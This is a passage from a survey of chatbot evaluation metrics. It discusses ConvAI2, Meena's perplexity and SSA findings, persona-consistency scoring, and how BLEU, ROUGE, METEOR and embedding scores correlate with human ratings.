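ConvAI2, a competition that Dinan and colleagues ran, ended in December 2018 and tested the same measures on a larger scale. The original test conversations were already public, so the organizers collected 1,015 new ones with 100 new personas and kept them hidden from the 23 entrants. They ranked each team by its best position on perplexity, hits@1 or F1 and invited the top seven to a human evaluation, which six joined. Mechanical Turk workers held a total of 100 short conversations with each system and rated how much they had enjoyed them on a scale of 1 to 4.

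The training data are the same as in PersonaChat. The paper lists 17,878 conversations, exactly twice the original 8,939, presumably because the organizers counted each conversation once for each speaker. Hits@1 and F1 are on a scale of 0 to 100 here.

| System | Perplexity | hits@1 | F1 | Enjoyment (1–4) | Persona detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | – | 17.1 | 17.77 | 3.11 | 0.90 |
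| Hugging Face | 16.28 | 80.7 | 19.5 | 2.68 | 0.98 |
| Little Baby | – | 64.8 | – | 2.44 | 0.79 |
| Key-value memory (baseline) | – | 55.2 | 11.9 | 2.44 | 0.76 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 29.94 | 13.8 | 16.91 | 2.33 | 0.93 |
| Happy Minions | 29.01 | – | 16.01 | 1.92 | 0.46 |
| ADAPT Centre | 31.4 | – | 18.39 | 1.60 | 0.93 |
| Human | – | – | – | 3.48 | 0.96 |

Hugging Face led on every automatic measure, but people clearly preferred Lost in Conversation, whose hits@1 was only 17.1. ADAPT Centre came second on F1 and last in the human evaluation. The organizers' baseline had a lower F1 than every finalist with an F1 score, but people rated it as highly as the third-placed team. Across the six systems in the table with both scores, the Spearman correlation between F1 and enjoyment is 0.14. Lower perplexity went with higher enjoyment, with a correlation of 0.8 in magnitude, but that figure covers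 only four systems and excludes the winner, Lost in Conversation. Dinan and colleagues considered their data too sparse to measure such correlations thoroughly.

The organizers also found that a single reply, strung together from frequent words in the training data, beat every entrant on F1. A program that always answered "i am you to do and your is like" scored 19.6 on the hidden test set, against 19.5 for Hugging Face, and 20.5 against 19.1 on the validation set. F1 ignores word order and counts a match on "you" as much as a match on a word that carries the meaning, so common words in any order score points against almost every reply. For example, one recorded message in PersonaChat is "I am good thank you, how are you." It has eight words and the nonsense sentence has nine. They share "i", "am" and one "you", so F1 is 2 × 3 / (8 + 9), or 0.35.

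Two annotators reread a sample of conversations, without knowing which system had produced them, to find out why people had preferred Lost in Conversation. Both agreed with the workers. A common complaint about the Hugging Face system was that it asked too many questions. In its 100 conversations, it began 107 messages with a question word, whereas humans did so 12 times. Dinan and colleagues suggest only tentatively that this is why it lost, since the two systems differed in other ways too, such as Lost in Conversation also being trained on DailyDialog and Reddit comments.

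None of the three automatic measures would reveal such a habit, because each scores one reply at a time, after a context that two humans wrote. A question may be a good reply in that context, and only becomes tiresome when the system has already asked several. The same applies to contradictions, such as when one competitor's system described itself as a professional runner and then said that it was not very athletic.

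Persona detection has a different weakness, because a system can score well on it without being enjoyable to talk to. Workers recognized Hugging Face's persona slightly more often than a human's, and ADAPT Centre's almost as often, although they enjoyed talking to ADAPT Centre least. Dinan and colleagues often saw systems repeat persona sentences almost word for word, which makes a character easy to recognize but does little to improve the conversation.

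The competition's human evaluation also had problems. Volunteers on Facebook Messenger and Telegram tried the systems too, but many of their conversations were senseless or offensive. One volunteer wrote little except "Bye" and rated the system 5 out of 5. The organizers discarded all the volunteers' results and relied on the paid workers.

### Meena: perplexity within one family of models

Google researchers published strong evidence in favor of perplexity two years after PersonaChat. For *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained many versions of a chat model called Meena on 40 billion words of public social media conversations, varying its size, training time and architecture. Crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the context. For example, "That's nice" makes sense as a reply to someone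 who says they love tennis, but it isn't specific because it would fit many other remarks.

The sensibleness and specificity average, or SSA, is the average of the two percentages. Including specificity keeps evasive systems from scoring well. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" was sensible 70% of the time and never specific, so its SSA was 35%.

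Versions with lower perplexity scored higher on SSA. When workers chatted freely with the versions, a linear fit on perplexity explained 93% of the variation in SSA (R² = 0.93, a correlation of about −0.96). R² was similar, at 0.94, on a fixed set of 1,477 contexts, which suggests that the result does not depend on the choice of contexts. The best version's SSA was 72%, compared with 86% for humans.

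These versions had the same training data, vocabulary and procedure for producing replies, so little besides the quality of prediction could vary. Perplexity can be misleading when these conditions change, as Adiwardana and colleagues showed by changing the reply procedure. When Meena drew 20 candidate replies at random and sent the most probable one, its SSA was about 10 points higher than when it sent a single random draw. Restricting each draw to the 40 most likely tokens, along with changing how strongly the draws favored likely tokens, then raised SSA from 72% to 74%. A rule against repeating earlier turns raised it to 79%. The model's perplexity stayed the same throughout, because none of these changes affects the probabilities it gives to a recorded reply.

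The repetition rule also shows why it matters whether the context includes the model's own messages. About a third of the free conversations with the 72% version contained repetitions towards the end. Perplexity on recorded conversations cannot detect these repetitions, because the model never has to continue its own earlier messages.

The vocabulary matters because perplexity is an average per token. Meena splits text into pieces of words, from a vocabulary of about 8,000. Suppose a model that predicts whole words has a perplexity of 35, and another model gives exactly the same probability to every reply but uses 1.5 pieces per word on average. The second model's perplexity is 35 to the power 1/1.5, or about 10.7, even though it predicts no better. Meena's best perplexity of 10.2 therefore does not show that it predicts better than Hugging Face's ConvAI2 system, which scored 16.28. The two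 scores also come from different test conversations.

People may also care about something other than sense and specificity. Each of the many questions the Hugging Face system asked could have been both sensible and specific. In the 2018 PersonaChat evaluation, perplexity fell from 38.08 to 34.54 but engagingness did not change, although the difference in perplexity may have been too small for people to notice. Perplexity is thus a reasonable guide for choosing between versions of one model under fixed conditions. Using it to compare unrelated chat systems is much riskier, and impossible if one system's probabilities are unavailable.

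### Scoring persona consistency in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers still score replies by comparing them with the recorded ones. LAPDOG, a system from 2023, looks up short stories to add detail to its persona, and its developers used F1 and similar scores for both training and testing. Zhang and Traum re-examined it and found that the original program dropped some turns from the conversation and assigned others to the wrong speaker. They retrained LAPDOG and a version without stories on complete ConvAI2 conversations. LAPDOG had the higher F1, 18.06 against 17.23, but two human raters gave it an average of 2.45 out of 5 and the version without stories 2.83. With only 20 conversations, the difference in ratings is not statistically significant. The result casts doubt on the value of a small lead in F1, but it does not show that the stories made LAPDOG worse.

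More often, PersonaChat now supplies the characters, and a large language model receives the persona in its prompt. Researchers then need a score for persona consistency that doesn't depend on a recorded reply. Dinan and colleagues had suggested natural language inference for this purpose. In this task, a classifier decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The C score compares a reply u with every persona sentence pⱼ and adds up the results:

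C(u) = Σ NLI(u, pⱼ),

where NLI is 1 if the reply implies the persona sentence, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 otherwise.

In *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation*, Jun and Lee (2025) used a version of this score on about 58,000 conversations between ConvAI2 characters, with four language models writing both sides. They compared pairs of characters whose persona sentences were all negative with pairs whose sentences were all positive. For three of the four models, the negative pairs had the higher C score, which suggests better consistency, but they had a higher share of contradictions with all four. With Ministral-8B, for example, the negative pairs had a C score of 0.778 and contradictions in 9.9% of cases, compared with 0.595 and 5.8% for the positive pairs. A model that constantly mentions its persona gains points for agreement but also has more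 chances to contradict itself, so its C score can rise along with its contradictions.

The C score also does not measure whether the persona is relevant at that point in the conversation. Shin, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation*, tested this on PersonaChat with four language models, including GPT-4.1. They selected messages whose topic was unrelated to any persona sentence, so a natural reply would usually leave the persona out. The average C score was 0.112 when the models were given no persona and 0.919 when they were given all of it. Two other consistency measures also rose. One takes each persona keyword's similarity to the closest keyword in the reply, and the other is an F1 score for word overlap between the persona and the reply. All three give their best scores to replies that bring up the persona even when it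 is irrelevant. In one example, a partner asks about knitting, the character's favorite hobby, and the model mentions an unrelated tattoo.

People seem to dislike this. Shin and colleagues reduced it by subtracting from the model's internal activations a pattern associated with irrelevant persona sentences. In 50 pairs of PersonaChat replies, raters judged the altered model's persona use more appropriate 76% of the time and its replies more coherent 68% of the time. This fits Zhang and colleagues' 2018 finding that a much simpler system was less engaging when given a persona.

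Shin and colleagues also compared the consistency measures with human ratings of appropriate persona use. On 500 replies with one rating each, the three correlations were between −0.043 and 0.026. They proposed a measure that compares the topics of the reply with those of the partner's last message and gives lower scores for both too much and too little persona. Its correlation was 0.093, higher but still very weak. The measure also gives lower scores when a speaker changes the subject, as people often do in chat.

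The raters disagreed about what was appropriate. In a second round, three workers rated each of 100 replies, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.155. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level. If this is roughly the reliability of one rater, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.35, and even a perfect metric would be expected to correlate with that average at only about 0.6. The new measure's correlation was 0.155, so noise in the ratings explains only part of its weakness. The keyword measure's correlation was −0.235, so people tended to give lower ratings to replies that were closer to the persona.

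Another approach is to ask how much persona people show when they talk to each other. Bao, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *EVAL4SIM*, use PersonaChat's human conversations as the standard and deduct points for deviations in either direction. In one test, a search program receives a persona and has to find the conversation in which its speaker took part. If this is harder than with human conversations, the simulated speaker shows too little of the persona, and if it is easier, too much. Other tests cover the speaker's writing style and the flow from turn to turn. For these two, the similarity to human conversation is

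1 − |S − H| / H,

where S is the raw score for the simulated conversations and H the score for the human ones.

No model matched people on everything. Qwen3 14B was closest to the human level of stylistic distinctness, with a similarity of 0.976, but came ninth out of ten on flow. The human standard is rather artificial, since PersonaChat's speakers were paid workers playing invented characters under a word limit and a ban on copying. Length may also affect the results. The models' conversations averaged 25 to 35 messages, compared with about 16 for the human ones, so the search program had more text to match.

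Several recent studies look at consistency over longer conversations, which PersonaChat cannot test. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checks each line against the persona in the prompt and uses a question-and-answer check. It found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did worse on the questions as conversations grew longer, and that reinforcement learning kept models closer to their personas. *PICon* (2026) questions persona agents over many turns to test what they assert about themselves. None of the eight agents tested did well on all three of its dimensions.

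Other researchers measure consistency without using a written persona as the standard. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, infer personas from ordinary users' chats with language models, with no record of the users' actual personalities. They have the simulated user describe its own personality once and act twice, and correlate the description with the behavior on six personality traits. A simulated user with the wrong personality could still score well if it described and acted out that personality consistently. However, on well-documented characters whose traits volunteers had already rated, the method ranked the ways of constructing personas in the same order as the volunteers' ratings did.

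## BLEU and other scores of word overlap with a reference

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM designed BLEU in 2002 for machine translation, where two good translations of a sentence usually share many words. Liu and colleagues recount that Alan Ritter and colleagues built a Twitter chatbot in 2011 by treating each reply as a translation of the context. The chatbot beat systems that searched for existing replies, both on BLEU and with human raters. Other researchers then used BLEU to evaluate many kinds of chat system, in most cases with only one reference per context.

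### How BLEU works

BLEU starts from precision, the share of the reply's n-grams that also occur in the reference. For n-grams of length n,

pₙ = Σ min(count of g in the reply, count of g in the reference) / Σ count of g in the reply,

where both sums run over all the different n-grams g in the reply. Taking the smaller of the two counts, which is known as clipping, stops a reply from collecting points by repeating itself. If the reference is "yes i really love dogs", the reply "dogs dogs dogs dogs dogs" would have a single-word precision of 5/5 without clipping. With clipping it has 1/5.

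BLEU-N takes the geometric mean of the precisions for lengths 1 to N and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU-N = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N),

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise,

where c is the number of words in the reply and r the number in the reference. Without the penalty, a system could reach perfect precision by replying with one or two safe words. Translation researchers nearly always set N to 4, while chat researchers often report BLEU-2 as well.

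The formula in Liu and colleagues' paper divides by the number of n-grams in the reference, which would make it a measure of recall, so extra words in a rambling reply would not lower its score. This is probably a slip, since they call the quantity precision. The original definition divides by the number of n-grams in the reply.

Here are five replies scored against "yes i really love dogs":

| Reply | p₁ | p₂ | Brevity penalty | BLEU-2 |
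|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes i really do | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.779 | 0.551 |
| no i really hate dogs | 3/5 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.387 |
| i really | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| dogs dogs dogs dogs dogs | 1/5 | 0/4 | 1 | 0 |
| absolutely they are wonderful animals | 0/5 | 0/4 | 1 | 0 |

"Absolutely they are wonderful animals" agrees with the reference but scores 0, the same as the nonsense reply above it. "No i really hate dogs" scores 0.387, although it means the opposite of the reference. It may be a good answer to a stranger's question, but its score comes only from sharing the words "i", "really" and "dogs" and the pair "i really" with the reference.

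BLEU also depends on where in the sentence a changed word falls. In Zhang and Traum's example about going to Disney World every year, a system repeats the reference but changes "Yes" to "No". Counting punctuation, both sentences have 11 tokens. The reply matches 10 of 11 single tokens, 9 of 10 pairs, 8 of 9 triples and 7 of 8 runs of four. The product of these fractions is 7/11, and its fourth root is 0.893, which agrees with the published BLEU of 89.32 on a scale of 0 to 100. If the system had kept "Yes" and changed "love" to "hate", more n-grams would contain the changed word and the score would be about 70. Neither score depends much on how badly the reply misrepresents the speaker.

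### Single replies, whole test sets and smoothing

A geometric mean is 0 if any of its factors is 0. None of the three-word sequences in "no i really hate dogs" occurs in the reference, so its BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 are both 0, regardless of any shorter matches. This matters a great deal when scoring individual chat replies, but seldom in translation, where researchers pool the counts over thousands of sentences.

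The usual remedy is smoothing, which replaces zero counts with small positive values. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) compares several of the many ways to do this. The choice of method can change the score considerably. Adding 0.1 to each zero count gives "no i really hate dogs" a BLEU-4 of 0.126, while adding 1 to both the matches and the total for every word sequence longer than one word gives it 0.376. Without smoothing the score is 0, and a researcher could report any of these three numbers as BLEU-4.

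Pooling also gives a different result from averaging. Suppose a second system reply to the same reference is "dogs are such wonderful animals". It shares one word and no pairs with the reference, so its BLEU-2 is 0, and the average for the two replies is 0.194. Corpus-level BLEU adds up the counts before dividing, which gives 4 of 10 words and 1 of 8 pairs. The score is √(0.4 × 0.125), or 0.224, because the match on "dogs" now counts. For BLEU-4, one run of four matching words anywhere in the test set makes the pooled score positive, and the shorter matches in every other reply then count too.

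### ROUGE-L, METEOR and word embeddings

ROUGE-L comes from research on summaries. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both the response and the reference, though not necessarily side by side. For "no i really hate dogs" this is "i really … dogs". Precision and recall are both 3/5, and ROUGE-L combines them into an F-score of 0.6.

METEOR first aligns the words of the reply with those of the reference. It matches identical words, words with the same stem (such as "dog" and "dogs"), synonyms from a dictionary database, and paraphrases. The score combines precision and recall over the aligned words. A reply that says "glad" where the reference has "happy" can therefore get credit for the synonym, but a reply that makes a different point still scores badly.

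Embedding scores drop the demand for matching words altogether. A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a program derives from the company a word keeps in a large body of text, so words with similar neighbours get similar vectors. Researchers compare two vectors a and b by their cosine, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Three simple scores were common in chat research:

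- Embedding average takes the mean of the word vectors in each text and compares the two means.
- Vector extrema builds one vector per text by keeping, in each dimension, the value furthest from zero. Common words tend to have vectors near zero, so rarer and more informative words dominate.
- Greedy matching pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the cosines. It does this in both directions and takes the mean of the two results.

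BERTScore, a later relative of greedy matching, uses vectors from the language model BERT, which gives a word a different vector in each sentence.

Liu and colleagues suggest reading the three simple scores as measures of whether a reply stays on the reference's topic, which isn't enough to make it a good reply. In one of their Twitter examples, a person says they have never felt so sad, and the reference reply offers to listen. A system replied, "i know, i 'm just so happy for you!!!!!!!" The volunteers gave this reply a low rating, but its embedding scores were high, probably because both replies contain "i" several times and because "happy" has a vector close to that of "welcome", a word in the reference.

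### Why published BLEU scores are hard to compare

A program has to divide text into tokens before it counts n-grams, and how it does this can change the BLEU score of the same reply. For example, the reference might be "yes, i love dogs." and the reply "i really love dogs!" If the program splits only at spaces, "dogs." and "dogs!" are different tokens, so no pair of adjacent tokens matches and BLEU-2 is 0. If it also separates punctuation from words, the pair "love dogs" matches and BLEU-2 is 0.317.

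Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, measured the effect of such choices by processing one translation system's output and the references in several common ways. Across 12 language pairs, the scores differed by about 1.0 point on average and by up to 1.8 on a 100-point scale, more than the improvement many papers report. Other settings had larger effects. For English to Finnish, adding a second reference raised BLEU from 22.04 to 25.25. Replacing rare words with a placeholder in both the output and the references raised it from 22.2 to 25.4. Researchers can easily make this replacement by accident, and Post admits to a similar half-point error in an early version of the work.

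Dialogue papers also compute BLEU inconsistently. *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* (2021) examined work on MultiWOZ, a collection of task conversations such as hotel bookings. The original scoring program splits text at spaces, but some later researchers used it on output with punctuation attached to words. Others switched to the BLEU program in NLTK, a widely used Python library. According to *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021), faults in two of NLTK's smoothing methods could make scores for the same texts differ by up to 97% between versions of the library.

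The two sets of DailyDialog results in earlier sections were probably scored with different BLEU calculations. In 2017, Li and colleagues reported a BLEU-2 of 0.174 and a BLEU-4 of 0.009 for their HRED model. In 2019, Gupta and colleagues trained their own HRED, scored it on the same test conversations with the original references, and got 0.060 and 0.030. Their BLEU-2 is about a third of the 2017 figure, but their BLEU-4 is more than three times as high. A difference in model quality would usually move both scores in the same direction. Different smoothing is an obvious possibility, because smoothing raises BLEU-4 most.

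BLEU-4 is unstable for dialogue even under fixed settings. *Another Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2018) reports only BLEU-1 and BLEU-2. In its experiments, BLEU-4 was typically below 2 out of 100 and varied with the random starting point of training.

Post's remedy is a program called sacreBLEU. It takes untokenised text, splits it into tokens itself and prints a line recording every setting for authors to paste into their papers. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 translation papers, found that nearly 40% of those from 2019 and 2020 still compared their scores with ones copied from other papers, often without any way to tell whether the scores were comparable.

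For chat, *CoTK* (2020) offers a toolkit that makes BLEU comparable between systems with different tokenisers. In its demonstration on film subtitles, four versions of a small model, each with a different tokeniser, had BLEU-4 scores between 0.99 and 1.07. But researchers who write their own scripts still have to be careful with DailyDialog, whose text has spaces before punctuation, as in "excuse me . check please ." A modern language model writes normal punctuation, so a program that splits at spaces would miss matches at the end of nearly every sentence.

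### The 2016 test against human ratings

A careful researcher can avoid these bookkeeping problems. Liu and colleagues tested whether even a properly computed BLEU measures the quality of a chat reply. Their volunteers rated 100 replies from Twitter and 100 from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a collection of technical-support chats. The replies came from two search systems, an HRED model and humans, and some were random lines. Their ratings covered the scale fairly evenly, which should make it easier for a metric to distinguish good replies from bad ones.

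| Score | Twitter, Spearman | Twitter, Pearson | Ubuntu, Spearman | Ubuntu, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Greedy matching | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Embedding average | 0.23 | 0.20 | −0.14 | −0.16 |
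| Vector extrema | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

With 100 replies, a correlation has to exceed about 0.2 to be statistically significant. BLEU-2 and the embedding scores exceed this on Twitter, but no metric does on Ubuntu. Ratings from the two halves of the volunteers correlated at about 0.95 on both collections, so there was a stable opinion for a metric to match. But because the sample is small, the 95% interval for BLEU-2's correlation of 0.36 on Twitter runs from roughly 0.17 to 0.52, and a true correlation of 0.2 on Ubuntu could easily have gone unnoticed.

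The BLEU-4 row looks respectable by Spearman, but longer matches contribute almost nothing to it. Only four of the replies had a BLEU-4 above one billionth. For the rest, the score depended on the smoothing. If a tiny constant ε stands in for p₃ and p₄, then, leaving the brevity penalty aside,

BLEU-4 ≈ (p₁ × p₂ × ε²)^(1/4) = √ε × √(BLEU-2),

which puts the replies in the same order as BLEU-2. That explains why the Spearman values are so close. The Pearson value is much lower, presumably because the few replies with a real four-word match have scores many millions of times higher than all the others. Liu and colleagues advise chat researchers to use BLEU-2 rather than BLEU-3 or BLEU-4, while allowing that a larger test set might favour the longer versions.

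BLEU-2's correlation with human ratings fell when Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words such as "the", which carry little meaning. The Spearman correlation dropped from 0.36 to 0.20 and the Pearson correlation from 0.39 to 0.13. If BLEU-2 had reflected what the replies were about, removing these words should have raised the correlations.

BLEU also depends on how close a reply is to the reference in length. Liu and colleagues divided the Twitter replies into those within about six words of the reference's length and those that differed by more. Average BLEU-2 was 0.074 in the first group and 0.042 in the second. The volunteers' average ratings were 2.66 and 2.57, a difference that could easily be due to chance. BLEU applies a brevity penalty to replies much shorter than the reference, and the extra words in longer replies lower their precision, but the volunteers evidently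 did not mind either kind of mismatch.

On the full test sets, the embedding scores separated the systems with high statistical confidence. On Ubuntu, embedding average was 0.650 for a neural search system, 0.580 for HRED and 0.130 for a simple language model, each with a margin of error of 0.003. These narrow margins show only that the averages would be much the same on another sample of contexts. Reporting the gaps as significant differences in quality could have misled readers, because embedding average had a slightly negative correlation with human ratings on the same kind of conversation.

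Liu and colleagues think the Ubuntu replies were harder because good ones contain specific technical terms that the systems rarely produced, and perhaps because technical questions allow more varied answers. They also expect BLEU to do better where the content is fixed in advance, for example when a program has to put a given dialogue act into words.

### Adding references

BLEU can be defended on the grounds that it was never tested fairly, since its designers meant it to be used with several references. Liu and colleagues left open whether more references would help in chat. Earlier attempts to add references had mostly searched Twitter for other plausible replies. One such metric, deltaBLEU, uses human ratings to weight the retrieved references, and it had shown a weak to moderate correlation with human judgment.

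Gupta and colleagues gave the defence a proper test with the four extra replies they had collected for each context in DailyDialog's test portion. For 100 of these contexts they gathered replies from four systems and one more from a person. Five crowd workers rated each of the 500 replies for appropriateness from 1 to 5. With several references, Gupta and colleagues compare the reply with each one separately and keep the highest score:

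score(y, R) = max d(y, r) over all references r in R,

where d is any of the overlap or embedding scores. In a restaurant scene, a guest asks for the check and a system answers that it will grab it and be right back. People rated this 5. The recorded reply asks how everything was, so BLEU-2 was only 0.03. One of the new references was "i 'll be right back with it", and BLEU-2 rose to 0.33.

| Score | Spearman, one reference | Spearman, five | Pearson, one reference | Pearson, five |
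|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.024 | 0.157 | 0.118 | 0.219 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.025 | 0.208 | 0.180 | 0.291 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.035 | 0.220 | 0.138 | 0.233 |
| METEOR | 0.106 | 0.225 | 0.187 | 0.286 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.072 | 0.220 | 0.141 | 0.280 |
| Embedding average | 0.030 | 0.125 | −0.007 | 0.064 |
| Vector extrema | 0.192 | 0.279 | 0.211 | 0.295 |
| Greedy matching | 0.131 | 0.237 | 0.115 | 0.235 |

Every score improved. With one reference, BLEU-2's rank correlation on DailyDialog was almost zero, compared with 0.36 on Twitter, a gap too wide to be due to chance alone. The two datasets differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that Liu and colleagues' replies included random lines and Gupta and colleagues' did not. The Pearson correlation of 0.180 is probably partly due to a few replies with a large overlap, some of which may have come from duplicates in DailyDialog.

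Even after the improvement, BLEU-2 has a Pearson correlation of just 0.291 with the ratings, which means it accounts for about 8% of their variation. Disagreement among the raters can't be the main cause of the low correlation. If their average kappa of 0.43 is roughly the reliability of one rater, a perfect metric should have a correlation of about 0.89 with the mean of five ratings.

Adding still more references would probably not close the gap either. The correlation rose steeply up to three to five references, then slowly, and levelled off at about eight. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that four to eight references cover most of what people might say. But if eight references cover the good replies and the correlation is still modest, much of the error must come from counting words rather than from missing references.

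Extra references can correct BLEU's low scores for good replies that differ from the recorded one, but not its high scores for bad replies that resemble it. A reply's score is its maximum over all the references, so adding one can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. "No i really hate dogs" will score at least 0.387 whatever other references workers write. Each new reference also gives poor replies another chance to match a few words, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that dull replies benefit from this too.

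They report that system-level correlations were near zero with one reference and clearly higher with several, but this rests on four systems and the human replies. The human replies led clearly on BLEU-2 with several references, but that lead may be inflated. Each worker wrote all four new replies to a context, and one of the four served as the human reply, so some of its references probably came from the same person. With several references, two embedding scores, greedy matching (0.765 against 0.756) and vector extrema, still put a basic Seq2Seq model slightly ahead of the human replies.

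### DailyDialog++

A year later, Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) introduced a larger collection, DailyDialog++, in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*. They took contexts from all of DailyDialog, not only the test portion. Many conversations were repeats that differed in spelling or in whether numbers were written as digits, so they kept about 11,000 of the 13,000. They cut longer conversations into pieces, which gave 19,071 contexts.

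Two or three in-house annotators each wrote one to three replies per context, up to five in total. They had to avoid stock answers such as "Sure" and write at least eight to ten words, and other annotators checked the replies. For 11,429 contexts, annotators also wrote five adversarial replies each, which borrow words from the context but make no sense as an answer. For example, after one speaker boasts of doing 30 push-ups a minute and the other doubts it, a suitable reply is "Start your timer, here we go" and an adversarial one is "Push up the window and look out for a minute".

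Sai and colleagues gave the metrics a fairly simple task, which was to score suitable replies higher than random ones. For each test context, the metric scored the five suitable replies and five random replies taken from other contexts. It compared each suitable reply with the other four, and each random reply with four of the suitable ones. Annotators had checked 500 of the random replies and confirmed that 95% were irrelevant, so a person would find the task easy.

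BLEU-2's correlation with the correct label, suitable or random, was 0.22 with a single reference and 0.40 with four. Sai and colleagues also chose the best cut-off for each metric on separate data and measured how often it sorted the replies correctly, where chance is 50%. With four references instead of one, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 68.7% for BLEU-2, from 59.5% to 68.4% for ROUGE-L and from 63.7% to 68.6% for BERTScore. BLEU-4 stayed near chance, rising from 51.2% to 53.5%. It made little difference whether they took the maximum score over the references, the average, or BLEU's own multi-reference score, which counts matches for each n-gram up to the most times it appears in any one reference.

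Even with four references, the overlap scores misclassified nearly a third of the replies, although the bad replies had nothing to do with the conversation. Sai and colleagues also tried deltaBLEU, which can count irrelevant replies as negative references to address an error that ordinary references don't correct. It did worse than plain BLEU-2, with a correlation of 0.29 and 64.9% of replies classified correctly. Random replies make poor negative examples because many of the words they share with any other reply are common ones.

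Sai and colleagues' 0.40 from DailyDialog++ and Gupta and colleagues' 0.29 measure different things. Sai and colleagues tested the overlap scores only on human-written replies with yes-or-no labels, while Gupta and colleagues used graded judgments of mostly machine-written replies. A metric can separate suitable replies from random ones but fail to tell a mediocre reply from a good one. The adversarial replies are also less of a problem for BLEU than for metrics that examine the context, because BLEU doesn't use the context.

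### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Chat systems have improved greatly since these studies, but overlap scores agree with human judgments about as well as they did before. *DRE* compares these scores with its own evaluator, which combines a small and a large language model. Three annotators rated 600 replies from DailyDialog++ and 600 written for PersonaChat contexts on naturalness, coherence, engagingness and grounding in the facts. The study correlates each metric with the average of these four ratings.

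| Score | DailyDialog++, Pearson | DailyDialog++, Spearman | PersonaChat, Pearson | PersonaChat, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.317 | 0.270 | 0.311 | 0.261 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.234 | 0.247 | 0.214 | 0.239 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.305 | 0.271 | 0.294 | 0.244 |
| METEOR | 0.196 | 0.142 | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| Vector extrema | 0.322 | 0.272 | 0.328 | 0.299 |
| BERTScore | 0.419 | 0.381 | 0.465 | 0.412 |

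BERTScore leads this group, and language models prompted to act as judges mostly did better still.

These correlations are probably too high. PersonaChat has no extra replies of its own, so GPT-4 wrote five suitable and five adversarial replies for each context, and native speakers revised the sampled ones to sound more human. If the sample reflects those proportions, about half the rated replies were deliberately bad, which probably raised the correlations much as random lines do.

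Zhang and Traum's comparison of LAPDOG with its version without stories contains no such deliberate failures. Averaged over the two systems, BLEU's Pearson correlation was 0.15 with one human rater's scores and 0.02 with the other's. The figures were −0.01 and 0.13 for ROUGE-L, and 0.09 and 0.19 for word F1. The two raters' scores correlated at 0.60 on one system's replies and 0.49 on the other's. With only 20 replies per system, each estimate is very rough, and a true correlation of 0.3 would not be surprising, but the results are no better than the older ones.

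The simpler system had a higher BLEU than LAPDOG, 8.03 against 6.56, and a slightly higher ROUGE-L, so these two scores ranked the systems as the human raters did, while F1 did not. But on the faulty conversations that the original program produced, LAPDOG had the higher ROUGE-L, 15.80 against 15.16, so a change in how the program prepared the context was enough to reverse the ROUGE-L ranking.

### BLEU as a rough check

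There is still a reasonable case for computing BLEU. It takes almost no processing time, requires no model, and gives exactly the same score years later if the settings are recorded. Post criticizes how researchers report BLEU but credits it with giving translation research a fast and cheap measure of progress for a decade and a half, alongside larger human evaluations.

In chat, BLEU is most useful as a warning during development. If BLEU-2 falls to a fraction of its previous value when a team trains a new version of its system, and the references and scoring program are the same, the team has good reason to look at the output. Something like this happened to Li and colleagues' HRED model when they first trained it on film subtitles. Such a drop may come from a broken tokeniser or from a change of style that users would welcome. The team can't tell which from BLEU, but can usually find out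 by reading 20 replies.

An unexpectedly high score deserves the same attention, since on DailyDialog it may come from memorised conversations.

A lead of one or two points between finished systems can come from punctuation, reply length or the smoothing method. Even with five references, BLEU-2 explains less than a tenth of the variation in people's ratings of individual replies. Training a system to raise its overlap score, as LAPDOG's developers did, also risks teaching it whatever patterns of length and phrasing the references happen to share.

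## Distinct-n and other measures of diversity

BLEU compares each reply with the references for its own context, so it can't show that a system gives many people the same reply, as chat systems of the 2010s often did. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a Seq2Seq model on film subtitles and found that four stock lines, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of its replies. They introduced distinct-n to measure whether the remedy they were testing made the replies more varied.

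### The "I don't know" problem

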